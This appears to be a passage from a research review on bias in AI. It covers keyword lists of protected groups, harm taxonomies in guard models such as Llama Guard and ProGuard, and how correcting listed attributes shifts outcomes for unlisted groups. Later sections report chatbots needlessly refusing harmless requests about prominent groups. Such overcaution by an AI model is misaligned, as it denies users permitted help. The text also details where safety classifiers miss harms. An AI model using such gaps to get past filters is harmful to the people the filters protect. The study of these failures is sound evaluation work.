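Udagawa and colleagues took ten classes of attributes from international companies' diversity policies. They used language models to suggest keywords, then chose the final ones by hand. The classes are nationality, race or ethnicity, religion, disability, gender and sexuality, economic status, place of residence, physical traits, fertility and diet (which covers vegans, for example). Nationality accounts for 63 of the 97 keywords. The researchers acknowledge that they left out age, marital status and political belief, so the pipeline cannot find old people, for instance.

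The classes are also incomplete. The keywords for gender and sexuality are "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans", so "gay" and "lesbian" are missing. Religion covers Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews and Muslims, but not Sikhs or atheists. No class covers caste.

To reduce stereotypes, Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences containing each keyword on a list. The word "terrorist" then appeared in sentences about Arabs 46% as often as before. The method would keep every negative sentence about Sikhs that did not contain a listed keyword. It can also remove useful information. The researchers' examples of sentences to thin out include a news report of three white men shouting racist comments as they attacked someone. The team did not train a language model on the balanced text, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

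### Whether to collect the data

Many of these problems would be smaller if companies asked people for more information about themselves, but Andrus and Villeneuve argue that this can harm the people it is meant to help. When a form lacks the right option or a program guesses wrongly, people learn that an institution does not recognise who they are. Governments can also use data on immigrants to find them. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it.

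People may also agree to one use of their data and then have it used for another. The US government built a tool called PATTERN from prisoners' demographic and criminal records to estimate their risk of reoffending and to guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 it began using the tool to help decide whom to move from federal prison to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The reply is that people can't correct a disparity they haven't measured, and the pandemic is also an example of this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but most state and local records often omitted it. As Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge, this largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved. They add that without such data, companies tend to release a system, wait for someone to expose discrimination,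 and then patch it. Some companies may prefer not to know whether their systems discriminate, since evidence of discrimination can make them legally liable.

The reply justifies measuring disparities, but not keeping a label on every customer. A lender can estimate approval rates from a voluntary survey of some applicants, with an outside auditor holding the answers and deleting them afterwards. This would avoid much of the surveillance, though people with the most to fear might still decline to answer. The survey would not supply enough labels for adversarial or constrained training on a small group.

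Disparities affecting small groups are hard to measure even when everyone answers honestly. With 40 non-binary applicants, a 35-point gap in approval rates would be hard to miss, but a 10-point gap could easily be chance. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest small-scale and qualitative research as another way to find such disparities, and recommend letting the groups concerned help decide what data to collect. Interviews could also uncover causes that approval rates can't show. For example, a lender that interviewed the 30 non-binary applicants it had refused might learn that its identity check rejects people whose documents list different genders.

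## Harm taxonomies in safety filters

A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harmful content, unlike the lists in the previous sections, which cover groups of people or the words for them. Companies build harm taxonomies into guard models, which check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers.

### From a conversation to a label

Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, works much like most others. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the steps for the latest version, Llama Guard 4.

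1. A developer gives the guard a list of harm categories, either as bare names, such as "Hate", or with a definition of each.
2. A program adds the conversation and specifies whether the guard should judge the user's last message or the chatbot's.
3. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe".
4. If the answer is "unsafe", the guard adds the codes of the categories that the message violates.

In symbols,

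guard(conversation, list) → safe, or unsafe + categories from the list

Suppose a user asks how to launder money through a café. The guard should label the request "unsafe" and give the code for non-violent crimes, and the application can then block it. If a message involves a harm that the list omits, this format only lets the guard label it safe or assign it to the closest category.

If a developer supplies category names without definitions, the guard model applies whatever meaning of "Hate" it learned in training, and nobody can tell from the instructions which groups that category protects.

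### The MLCommons list and Llama Guard

Many developers take their categories from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the consortium's benchmark of the same name, which grades chatbots on 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Five hazards are physical: violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Another five are hate, defamation, non-violent crime, privacy violations and intellectual property violations. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, such as an app for children.

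Version 1.1 of the AILuminate benchmark added French and kept the same 12 hazards, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, and MLCommons still described 12 in June 2026. Meta based Llama Guard 4's 14 categories on the MLCommons list and added abuse of code interpreters, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Meta also gave elections their own category. The two lists differ more in how they define the categories than in what they call them.

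| Content | MLCommons | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Unacceptable without a disclaimer | Unacceptable |
| Information on how to vote | Unacceptable without a disclaimer | Unacceptable if false |
| Threats and psychological abuse | Named under non-violent crimes | Not named |
| Hate | Names no attributes | Names 11 attributes |
| Biased decisions | No category | No category |

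The MLCommons hate category rules out responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". It doesn't specify these characteristics and gives only three examples of grounds that do not count: profession, political affiliation and criminal history. This avoids the closed list that caused trouble for Facebook, but annotators have to decide whether age, social class or immigration status is sensitive. The guidance also favours treating truly ambiguous content as benign, which could leave groups of uncertain status unprotected.

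Llama Guard 4 names 11 attributes: race, colour, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. These are the ten characteristics in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, plus colour. The list omits social class, immigration status and age, even in the limited form that Meta's human reviewers use. A second sentence in the definition names no group but forbids content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". A guard could use that sentence to flag a stereotype about old people, but the definition doesn't require it. Even the 11 named attributes may not get equal protection in practice.

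### Harms with no category

MLCommons excludes bias because its benchmark judges single responses, and it counts bias among the hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions to assess. This reason is partly sound. A letter refusing a loan to a 70-year-old contains nothing hateful, and the invented lender's 50-point age gap appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A guard that reads one conversation at a time could not detect that gap even if its list included bias. Listing bias would still help it catch open discrimination, such as a chatbot advising a landlord to turn away Dalits. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues list bias as a possible additional hazard.

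In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on a much wider range of harms. They extracted over 400 categories of risk from more than 150 laws, company policies and professional codes. For each rule, they had language models write test examples that broke it and similar ones that did not.

Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

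F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a guard needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

Llama Guard 4 scored 0.835 on cybersecurity and 0.053 on rules from the EU's AI Act, where it caught fewer than 4% of violations. The Act bans practices such as subliminal manipulation, and Llama Guard has no category for manipulation. The missing category explains at most part of the low score, because Llama Guard 2, an older model with a shorter list of categories, scored 0.478 on the same rules. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) scored 0.679.

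Llama Guard did improve on Instagram's rules, where its average score rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, with large gains on neglected harms such as misinformation. Kang and colleagues also found that all the guards together averaged 0.715 on Instagram's hate speech rules but only 0.273 on its rules about misrepresenting one's identity. Their own list has gaps too, since most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

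### A category that catches little

A filter can also miss a harm that is on its list. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) found this with "harmful advice" in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. To make guard models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, they had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, then trained six smaller models to reproduce its labels.

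One study merged the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories. One of these, harmful advice, covered specialised advice and any other harm that takes the form of advice. On the full benchmark of 6,361 separately labelled prompts, F1 for this category was about 0.20 and recall about 0.14, and the 8-billion-parameter model did as badly as one with 4 million parameters. Scores were higher but still low on a smaller, more balanced set of prompts from AILuminate.

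| Model | Parameters | F1, physical harm | F1, harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.775 | 0.416 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 0.610 | 0.407 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.698 | 0.419 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.703 | 0.309 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.668 | 0.294 |

da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition, since a much larger model did no better. In their view it is too wide, so that it overlaps with ordinary advice on one side and with crime on the other. The models usually called harmful advice safe or put it under "illicit acts". The second mistake matters less, because the application would still block the message. They propose going back to the narrower MLCommons definition and classifying advice on how to commit a crime as that crime.

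The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because the small models were trained on Llama Guard's labels and would share its mistakes whatever the definition. Llama Guard was not given the wider definition. It applied its own categories, and the researchers mapped its answers onto their seven categories.

The narrower definition may not be enough, since the AILuminate prompts already follow it and no model in the table scored above 0.42 on them. This may be partly because MLCommons judges the answer, and accepts advice that comes with a disclaimer, whereas these models were given only the request. "Should I stop taking my heart tablets?" is a reasonable question, and whether harm follows depends on the reply, so rewording the category would not help a guard that is given only the request.

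### Hiding half of the list

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to recognise when no category fits. They sorted about 87,000 texts and images into 11 broad categories with 28 subcategories. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list in the guard's instructions. If the right one was missing, they rewarded the guard for answering that nothing on the list fitted, and rewarded it further for proposing a suitable name for the missing category.

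To test it, they removed half the categories from each of several taxonomies. They then gave the models harmful content and scored whether a model recognised that content from the removed categories was not covered by the list, and how close its proposed category name came to the real one. For the second score, a program compared the name with a set of synonyms, giving 0 for anything too distant and 1 for a match. The table shows the average results over seven test sets.

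| Model | Recognising that no category fits (F1) | Naming the missing category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.430 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.264 | 0.130 |
| ProGuard, 3 billion parameters | 0.494 | 0.209 |
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.623 | 0.214 |

Yu and colleagues report gains of 52.6% in recognition and 64.8% in naming. The averages above match the reported gain in naming but give only 45% for recognition. The scores are also low, since a 64.8% improvement brings naming to just 0.214 out of 1.

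Even ProGuard's F1 of 0.623 is modest. A model that answered "none of these" every time would find all the hidden harms, giving it a recall of 1. If half the items came from removed categories, its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 0.67, slightly better than ProGuard's. The real share may not be exactly half, because categories vary in size. Yu and colleagues describe the task as still very difficult.

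The commercial models tended to force content into one of the remaining categories. This can be harmless when the goal is to block content, because a guard that puts a threat in the wrong category still labels it "unsafe". A more serious failure occurs when a guard labels an unlisted harm "safe". The test does not measure this failure, because every item was harmful and the models only had to categorize it.

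The hidden categories were also familiar, such as weapons, fraud and hate speech. ProGuard's training data included examples of many of them, and its rewards depended on names that the researchers had chosen. Its success at recovering hidden categories is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it would identify a harm that nobody has yet described.

### An "other" category

People who label training data can report harms missing from the list if the form lets them. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) tried this at NVIDIA in *AEGIS2.0*. Twelve annotators labelled conversations using twelve main categories. When none applied, they could choose "Other", then pick from a set of further harms or describe and explain the problem in their own words.

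The researchers later grouped these descriptions into nine new categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and high-risk government decision-making. This is good evidence that annotators can find harms that a list's creators overlooked. The new categories also improved the guard's ability to tell safe from unsafe content. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues attribute this to test data that contained harms such as phishing and malware, which the main categories did not cover.

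However, annotators filled in the open box only while the list was being made, and their answers made the list longer. A harm that first appears later has no category of its own unless someone repeats the exercise. The guard can still label it "Other", but it learns what "Other" means from the examples the annotators put there. Annotators also can't describe a harm they don't notice. Someone who does not know that a surname can reveal caste is unlikely to write "caste discrimination" in the box.

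Repeating the exercise regularly would help, especially with annotators from the communities that use the system. It would still miss harms like the lender's age gap, because each annotator sees only one conversation at a time.

### Policies supplied at the time of use

Some guard models take a policy that the developer writes and supplies with each conversation. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way and reason about the policy before they answer. Llama Guard 4 also accepts custom categories. A developer in India could add a paragraph on caste in an afternoon, without new training data.

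gpt-oss-safeguard does about as well as other guards on ordinary tests of safe and unsafe content. Yu and colleagues report that the 20-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 0.892 on users' prompts and 0.733 on chatbots' responses. They did not include it in the test with hidden categories.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, provide better evidence on new policies. They fine-tuned the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B on the data behind WildGuard, an existing guard. They trained one version to give its verdict at once and another to reason first. They tested the models on standard benchmarks and two collections of custom policies. Some policies banned tax or financial advice, and others relaxed the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game.

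| Model | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to answer at once | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to reason first | 0.841 | 0.878 |

WildGuard matched one of the fine-tuned models on the standard benchmarks but did far worse on custom policies, so a good score on the usual harms poorly predicts how a guard will handle a new rule. Reasoning raised the score by 0.033 on custom policies and by 0.009 on the standard benchmarks. Training on only 500 examples with reasoning gave a score of 0.864 on custom policies.

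These results show that a guard can enforce a rule that was missing from its training once someone writes the rule into the policy, but not that it will catch a harm missing from both. The developer who uses the guard now chooses the list, instead of the company that trains it. That developer may know the local users better, or may paste in the MLCommons categories. None of the policies that Sreedhar and colleagues describe adds a group of people, so it remains unknown how well a new paragraph on caste would work.

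A guard model can also accept a new list of categories but apply it badly. When Yu and colleagues asked models to sort harmful content into the Aegis 2.0 categories, Llama Guard 4 chose the right category 25% of the time, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a document of principles for how the models should behave. A general principle, such as avoiding serious harm to people, covers harms that nobody has named. It also applies to the chatbot itself, which can decline a request without matching it to a category.

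It is harder to establish whether a model acts on a general principle in a case its developers did not foresee. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks give some reason for doubt, since broad instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompts became realistic. Training on principles may work better than an instruction in a prompt, but developers still have to choose training and test cases, and those can leave out the same groups as a written list.

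Anthropic has also used constitutions to build guards, which it calls constitutional classifiers. The constitution describes which content to block and which to allow, and a language model uses it to write training examples (*HALOGUARD 1.0*, 2026). HaloGuard is an openly available guard built on the same idea, and its documentation shows in detail how principles turn back into categories.

HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content. Before generating any data, the developers divided these into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they produced requests to block and closely matched requests to allow. For example, a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question might both mention an "accelerant". The pairs train the guard to classify requests by the user's intent instead of by a single word.

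The method works well on known harms. The 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 0.909 on seven standard benchmarks and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.920 and wrongly flagged 3.5%. The constitution has a policy on bias and stereotyping, which MLCommons lacks, and a catch-all for other harmful content.

But those benchmarks mostly contain harms that guards already cover, such as violence, hate and self-harm, so the scores don't show how well the guard detects harms outside the 2,940 subcategories. A useful test would be to remove a whole policy, such as the one on bias, before generating any training data, then measure how often the finished guard still flagged violations of it.

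HaloGuard classifies messages using what it learned from its training examples, without referring to its constitution. Someone who finds a harm missing from its categories therefore has to write new subcategories, generate more data and retrain the model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the same person could add a sentence to the policy.

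## What correcting listed categories does to unlisted ones

When a developer corrects a model for the groups on a list, an unlisted group may end up better off, worse off or unchanged, even if the correction works perfectly for the listed groups. The invented lender from the first section approved 50 more women and 50 fewer men to equalise its approval rates by sex. All 100 of those people were under 60. The table shows what happens if some of them are 60 or over instead.

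| Effect on applicants aged 60 and over | Approved, 60 and over | Approved, under 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: 20 of the 50 extra women are 60 or over | 60 of 200 (30%) | 540 of 800 (67.5%) | 37.5 points |
| No effect: everyone affected is under 60 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 50 points |
| Harm: 20 of the 50 men who lose approval are 60 or over | 20 of 200 (10%) | 580 of 800 (72.5%) | 62.5 points |

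In every row the lender approves 60% of women and 60% of men.

The gap between groups can shrink while everyone does worse. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, tested four gender corrections on a model that predicted people's professions from short biographies. The correction that narrowed the gap most reduced the typical difference between women and men, across 28 professions, from 15.7 points to 12.0. But the share of women whose profession the model predicted correctly fell from 80.6% to 73.4%, and the share of men fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. INLP, the repeated projection method, narrowed the gap almost as much and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for each sex. The other two methods, one of them word-swap augmentation, barely lowered accuracy but narrowed the gap by 1.5 points at most. A correction can therefore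 harm the group it is meant to help, and a group that nobody measures has even less protection.

### Corrections that carry over

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, looked for a way to help groups for which developers have no labels. Their idea was to correct for a different set of groups, called proxies, and hope that the benefit would carry over. In one test they trained a classifier to predict high incomes from US census records, without telling it anyone's gender or race. They then adjusted its scores by group:

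new score = f(x) + β

Here f(x) is the classifier's original score for a person, and β is a constant that depends on the person's gender or, in a separate run, their race. The constants were chosen to meet one of two goals. Accurate coverage requires the classifier to predict a high income for the same share of a group as actually has one. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to recognise the same share of high earners in each group as in the whole population. The table gives the average error on new data, in percentage points.

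| Correction | Coverage error, gender | Coverage error, race | Equal opportunity error, gender | Equal opportunity error, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 3.73 | 6.04 | 8.66 |
| By gender | 0.48 | 2.23 | 0.43 | 8.53 |
| By race | 1.47 | 2.14 | 5.58 | 4.71 |

Correcting by gender improved coverage for racial groups almost as much as correcting by race did. It made almost no difference to equal opportunity for those groups, which is the clearest example here of a correction that barely affects groups defined by an unlisted attribute.

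Gupta and colleagues suspect that equal opportunity is the more fragile goal because it depends on how the true outcomes are distributed within each group. There may also be a simpler reason. If the classifier predicts too few high incomes overall, raising everyone's score improves coverage for every group, listed or not. But an increase that helps all groups equally doesn't improve equal opportunity, which compares each group with the average. If this is right, part of the carry-over came from fixing a general fault and had little to do with any link between gender and race.

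Small groups benefited least from correction in a test on recommendations in 24 languages and 35 countries. Correcting for every language removed the language error on the training data. On new data, it raised the error from 24.0 to 25.3 points for languages and from 21.9 to 23.9 for countries, because some languages had too few examples to learn from. Correcting only the ten largest languages lowered both errors by about a point. Most of the remaining error was in the smaller languages and countries, which got no correction.

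Gupta and colleagues argue that a proxy generally helps if the changes that make a model fair to the proxy groups also make it fairer to the real ones. If fairness to the proxy groups and fairness to the real groups require incompatible changes, correcting for the proxy can make the model both less fair to the real groups and less accurate.

In language models, too, correcting one category has improved others, though not always. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* describes an experiment with preference training, in which a model learns to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on gender questions from the BBQ benchmark, then tested them on the benchmark's other attributes. Accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, and it also rose on questions about transgender people, which the researchers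 had removed from the training set.

| Model | Average gain, all questions | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5% | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 3.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

Some of this gain is unrelated to fairness. Before training, Mistral often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed. After training, its share of valid answers to the age questions rose by 10.6 points. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, BBQ, so the models may have learned how it works.

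The averages also hide losses in some categories. On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always "unknown", all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. The models had started naming a person more often without evidence, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether their guesses followed stereotypes. Pooling the ambiguous and unambiguous questions would have hidden this change.

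Preference training can also extend a model's refusals to a group missing from its examples. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) report that a small model's refusal rate for hateful requests about a held-out group rose from 0.32 to 0.73. That is far more transfer than Garg and colleagues found for held-out identity words, but the test included no harmless requests, so part of the increase may come from the model learning to refuse more of everything.

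### One correction, four attributes

The most systematic evidence of harm comes from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They applied four techniques to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession one at a time, for a total of 160 interventions. They measured each intervention on all four attributes, which gave 160 evaluations on the targeted attribute and 480 on the other three.

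| Technique | What it does | Runs that reduced stereotyping on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Subtracts a bias direction from the activations at the next-to-last layer | 35% |
| Activation patching | Does the same at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Puts an instruction to avoid the bias before the text, with examples | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Trains small networks that alter some of the model's weights | 72.5% |

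The test was StereoSet, which gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation is that he doesn't speak English (the stereotype), another is that he went to college and teaches (its opposite), and the third is about dogs' tails. The combined score is

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

Here L measures coherence. It is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to at least one of the two relevant continuations than to the unrelated one. S is the percentage for which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite, and the ideal is 50. A perfectly coherent and unbiased model scores 100.

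The score improved significantly on the targeted attribute in 20.6% of cases, but it worsened significantly on the other attributes in 31.5% of evaluations, or about 151 of the 480. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would explain at most 24 of these, so the interventions clearly affected attributes they didn't target.

It is less clear that the interventions made the models more prejudiced. Suppose a model starts with L = 90 and S = 60, for a score of 72. An intervention lowers S to 57 but also lowers L to 80. The score falls to 68.8 even though the model now chooses stereotypes less often. Something like this probably happened often, since coherence fell in seven of the ten models. The average score for profession dropped by 3.16 points when profession was the target and by 3.20 when race was. If the harm came from shifting bias from one attribute to another, the profession score should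 have fallen less when profession was the target. The nearly equal losses look more like general damage to the model.

But some of the spillover does involve stereotypes. Chand and colleagues plotted changes in S alone and found that many interventions that reduced stereotyping on the target increased it elsewhere. We would expect this from overlapping directions, as in the earlier example with gender and age.

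Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in close connection with other attributes, but they point out that it has few test items, 78 compared with 976 for race. One changed answer about religion moves S by 1.3 points and the combined score by up to 2.6, while one changed answer about race moves the combined score by 0.2 at most. Religion is therefore likely to show extreme results in both directions even if it is no more vulnerable than race.

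Critics of StereoSet have found spelling and grammar errors in its items, and stereotypes that may be harmless. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also reflects the norms of English-speaking countries. The models they tested are small by current standards, and the smallest generally lost the most coherence, so the same techniques may do less damage to the models people use now. They also did not test age, disability or caste, which developers are more likely to leave off a list.

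The title refers to a theorem by Wolpert and Macready about performance averaged over all possible problems. The theorem doesn't imply that making a model fairer about gender must make it less fair about religion, because four attributes in ordinary English text are a tiny and closely related part of those problems. In the census results above, two of the four improved together.

Older research on ordinary classifiers provides firmer evidence of harm because it measured fairness separately from coherence. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* cites a 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. It also reviews a study by Dang and colleagues, which found that the damage depended on the method and, most of all, on how the attributes were correlated.

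### Whac-A-Mole

Image models often rely on shortcuts, clues such as the background of a photograph that usually go with the right answer but have nothing to do with it. In 2023 Li and colleagues described a similar effect in these models, which they named after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on another.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains when this happens, using a simplified model that adds up its evidence. Suppose a program classifies birds using three clues: the bird itself (2 points), the background (3 points), and a watermark (2.5 points). Each clue adds its points when it suggests the right answer and subtracts them when it is misleading. The program is right if the total is above zero. The table shows what happens if developers stop the program from using the background.

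| Photographs | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | −0.5 |

The correction turns right answers into wrong ones in the third row. The background had offset the misleading watermark, and once the background is removed, the watermark outweighs the bird. In general, removing a shortcut worth s points makes a group's correct answers wrong if the shortcut was helping the group and the group's total was no more than s. The lowest total still rises, from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model accuracy on the worst-off group never falls as developers remove more shortcuts.

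Real networks behaved much the same way. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction, and 98.2% with both.

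A harsher test used photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Alavi corrected for four of them. On images where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average, and none of these groups improved significantly. But the shortcuts were very strong and independent of one another, so correcting for one could not also weaken another. Human attributes overlap, so correcting for some could still produce benefits like those in the census data.

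The same arithmetic could apply to people. Suppose a lender's model scores men too high and night-shift workers too low. A man on night shifts who would repay may get his loan because the two errors cancel out. If the lender corrects only for sex, the man loses an advantage he had no right to, but the penalty for night work remains and he may be refused because of it. A woman on night shifts was already worse off and may gain from the correction.

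Developers can easily miss such losses because their tests usually cover only shortcuts they already know about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes this criticism and warns that removing known shortcuts can push models towards unknown ones.

### The same fairness score for different people

Even with the same dataset and listed attribute, the effect on an unlisted group may depend on which correction method the developer picks. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied several methods to five datasets, tuning them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. They then identified the people for whom each method changed the decision. Fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them, and on a credit dataset with parity in approval rates, the figure was below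 2%.

Some methods affected different people each time researchers ran them. On US income data, one method changed an average of 18.9% of decisions in each run, but only 0.06% of decisions changed in all ten runs. Another method, which involves no randomness, changed the same 11.2% every time.

The usual fairness measures would show none of this. Krco and colleagues cite a warning by Grari and colleagues that correcting a gender bias may do nothing for older people, the case in the middle row of the lender's table. A lender that changed its method, or just retrained its model, could move to another row while its approval rates by sex stayed the same, so checking an unlisted group once is not enough.

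### Which groups chatbots protect

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without help from a guard model. If that training carried over fully from one group to another, the chatbot would refuse the same hateful request whichever group it was about.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) by inserting the names of 41 groups into the same 800 harmful requests.

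| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists, with atheists and Christians close behind |

Among sexual orientations, all three models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its differences were not statistically significant. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each request only once. Their automatic labeling distinguished partial refusals from full compliance poorly but identified full refusals very well, so the ranking of refusal rates is fairly reliable.

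*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safer. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

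Needless refusals often involved prominent groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An older Llama model refused to answer someone who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. Strong protection can make a chatbot less useful to the people it is supposed to protect, and a group that developers overlooked may avoid this problem.

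Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude, on weaker evidence, that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata had the worst result for any group, producing harmful content in response to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability. But DeepSeek-R1-7B's highest rate, 0.59%, was for prompts about Jewish people.

The harm figures also depend on which model does the judging. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful responses to toxic prompts was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under another. That tenfold difference is larger than the difference between most of the groups. Under the first judge, for example, the rate was 0.04% for Muslims and 0.20% for women. The refusal rates for the same model were nearly identical under the two judges, at 8.6% and 8.7%, so the finding about needless refusals is much more reliable.

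Both audits also used limited lists of categories. Khorramrouz and Levy covered gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion, but not age, disability or caste. Al Hasan and Biswas took their groups from existing benchmarks and acknowledge that these are not exhaustive.

### Whether a list is to blame

The audits don't establish that chatbots protect some groups better because developers listed those groups and left others off, and some results count against the simplest version of that explanation. Lists such as Meta's consist of attributes rather than specific groups. National origin covers French people as much as Mexicans, and religion covers Taoists as much as Jews, so a missing attribute can't explain why models treat them differently. Women are covered by the most studied attribute, yet models refused harmful requests about them less often than requests about most other groups.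 Disability may also be less well protected, even though it is on Meta's list.

A list could still matter indirectly. Developers train refusals with examples, and whoever writes the examples may think of Mexicans more readily than Taoists. Al Hasan and Biswas think this kind of gap in the training data is the most likely explanation, because the pattern appears in models from different companies, but they say they cannot verify it from the models' behaviour. Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate causes, partly because companies disclose little about how they train their safeguards.

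Other causes would produce similar results. Web text contains far more discussion of antisemitism than of prejudice against Taoists, so a model could learn to treat the two prejudices differently before any safety training. Developers may also have chosen to treat groups differently, believing that mocking transgender people does more damage than mocking the French. In a benchmark that uses different prompts for each group, the prompts about one group may be harder to recognise as hateful.

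A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training the same model twice, with and without examples about one group, and comparing the two versions' answers to harmful and harmless requests about that group. If leaving the group out made little difference, as the held-out result of Brito and colleagues suggests it might, the cause would have to be something else.

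## Intersections of listed categories

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a US federal court ruled against five Black women who had sued the company for discrimination. General Motors had employed white women and Black men before 1964, but no Black women. When it cut jobs in the 1970s, it dismissed the newest workers first, so Black women lost their jobs because they had been unable to get hired earlier. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had long employed women. It told the plaintiffs to pursue any complaint about race in a separate case and would not let them argue a "combination of both".

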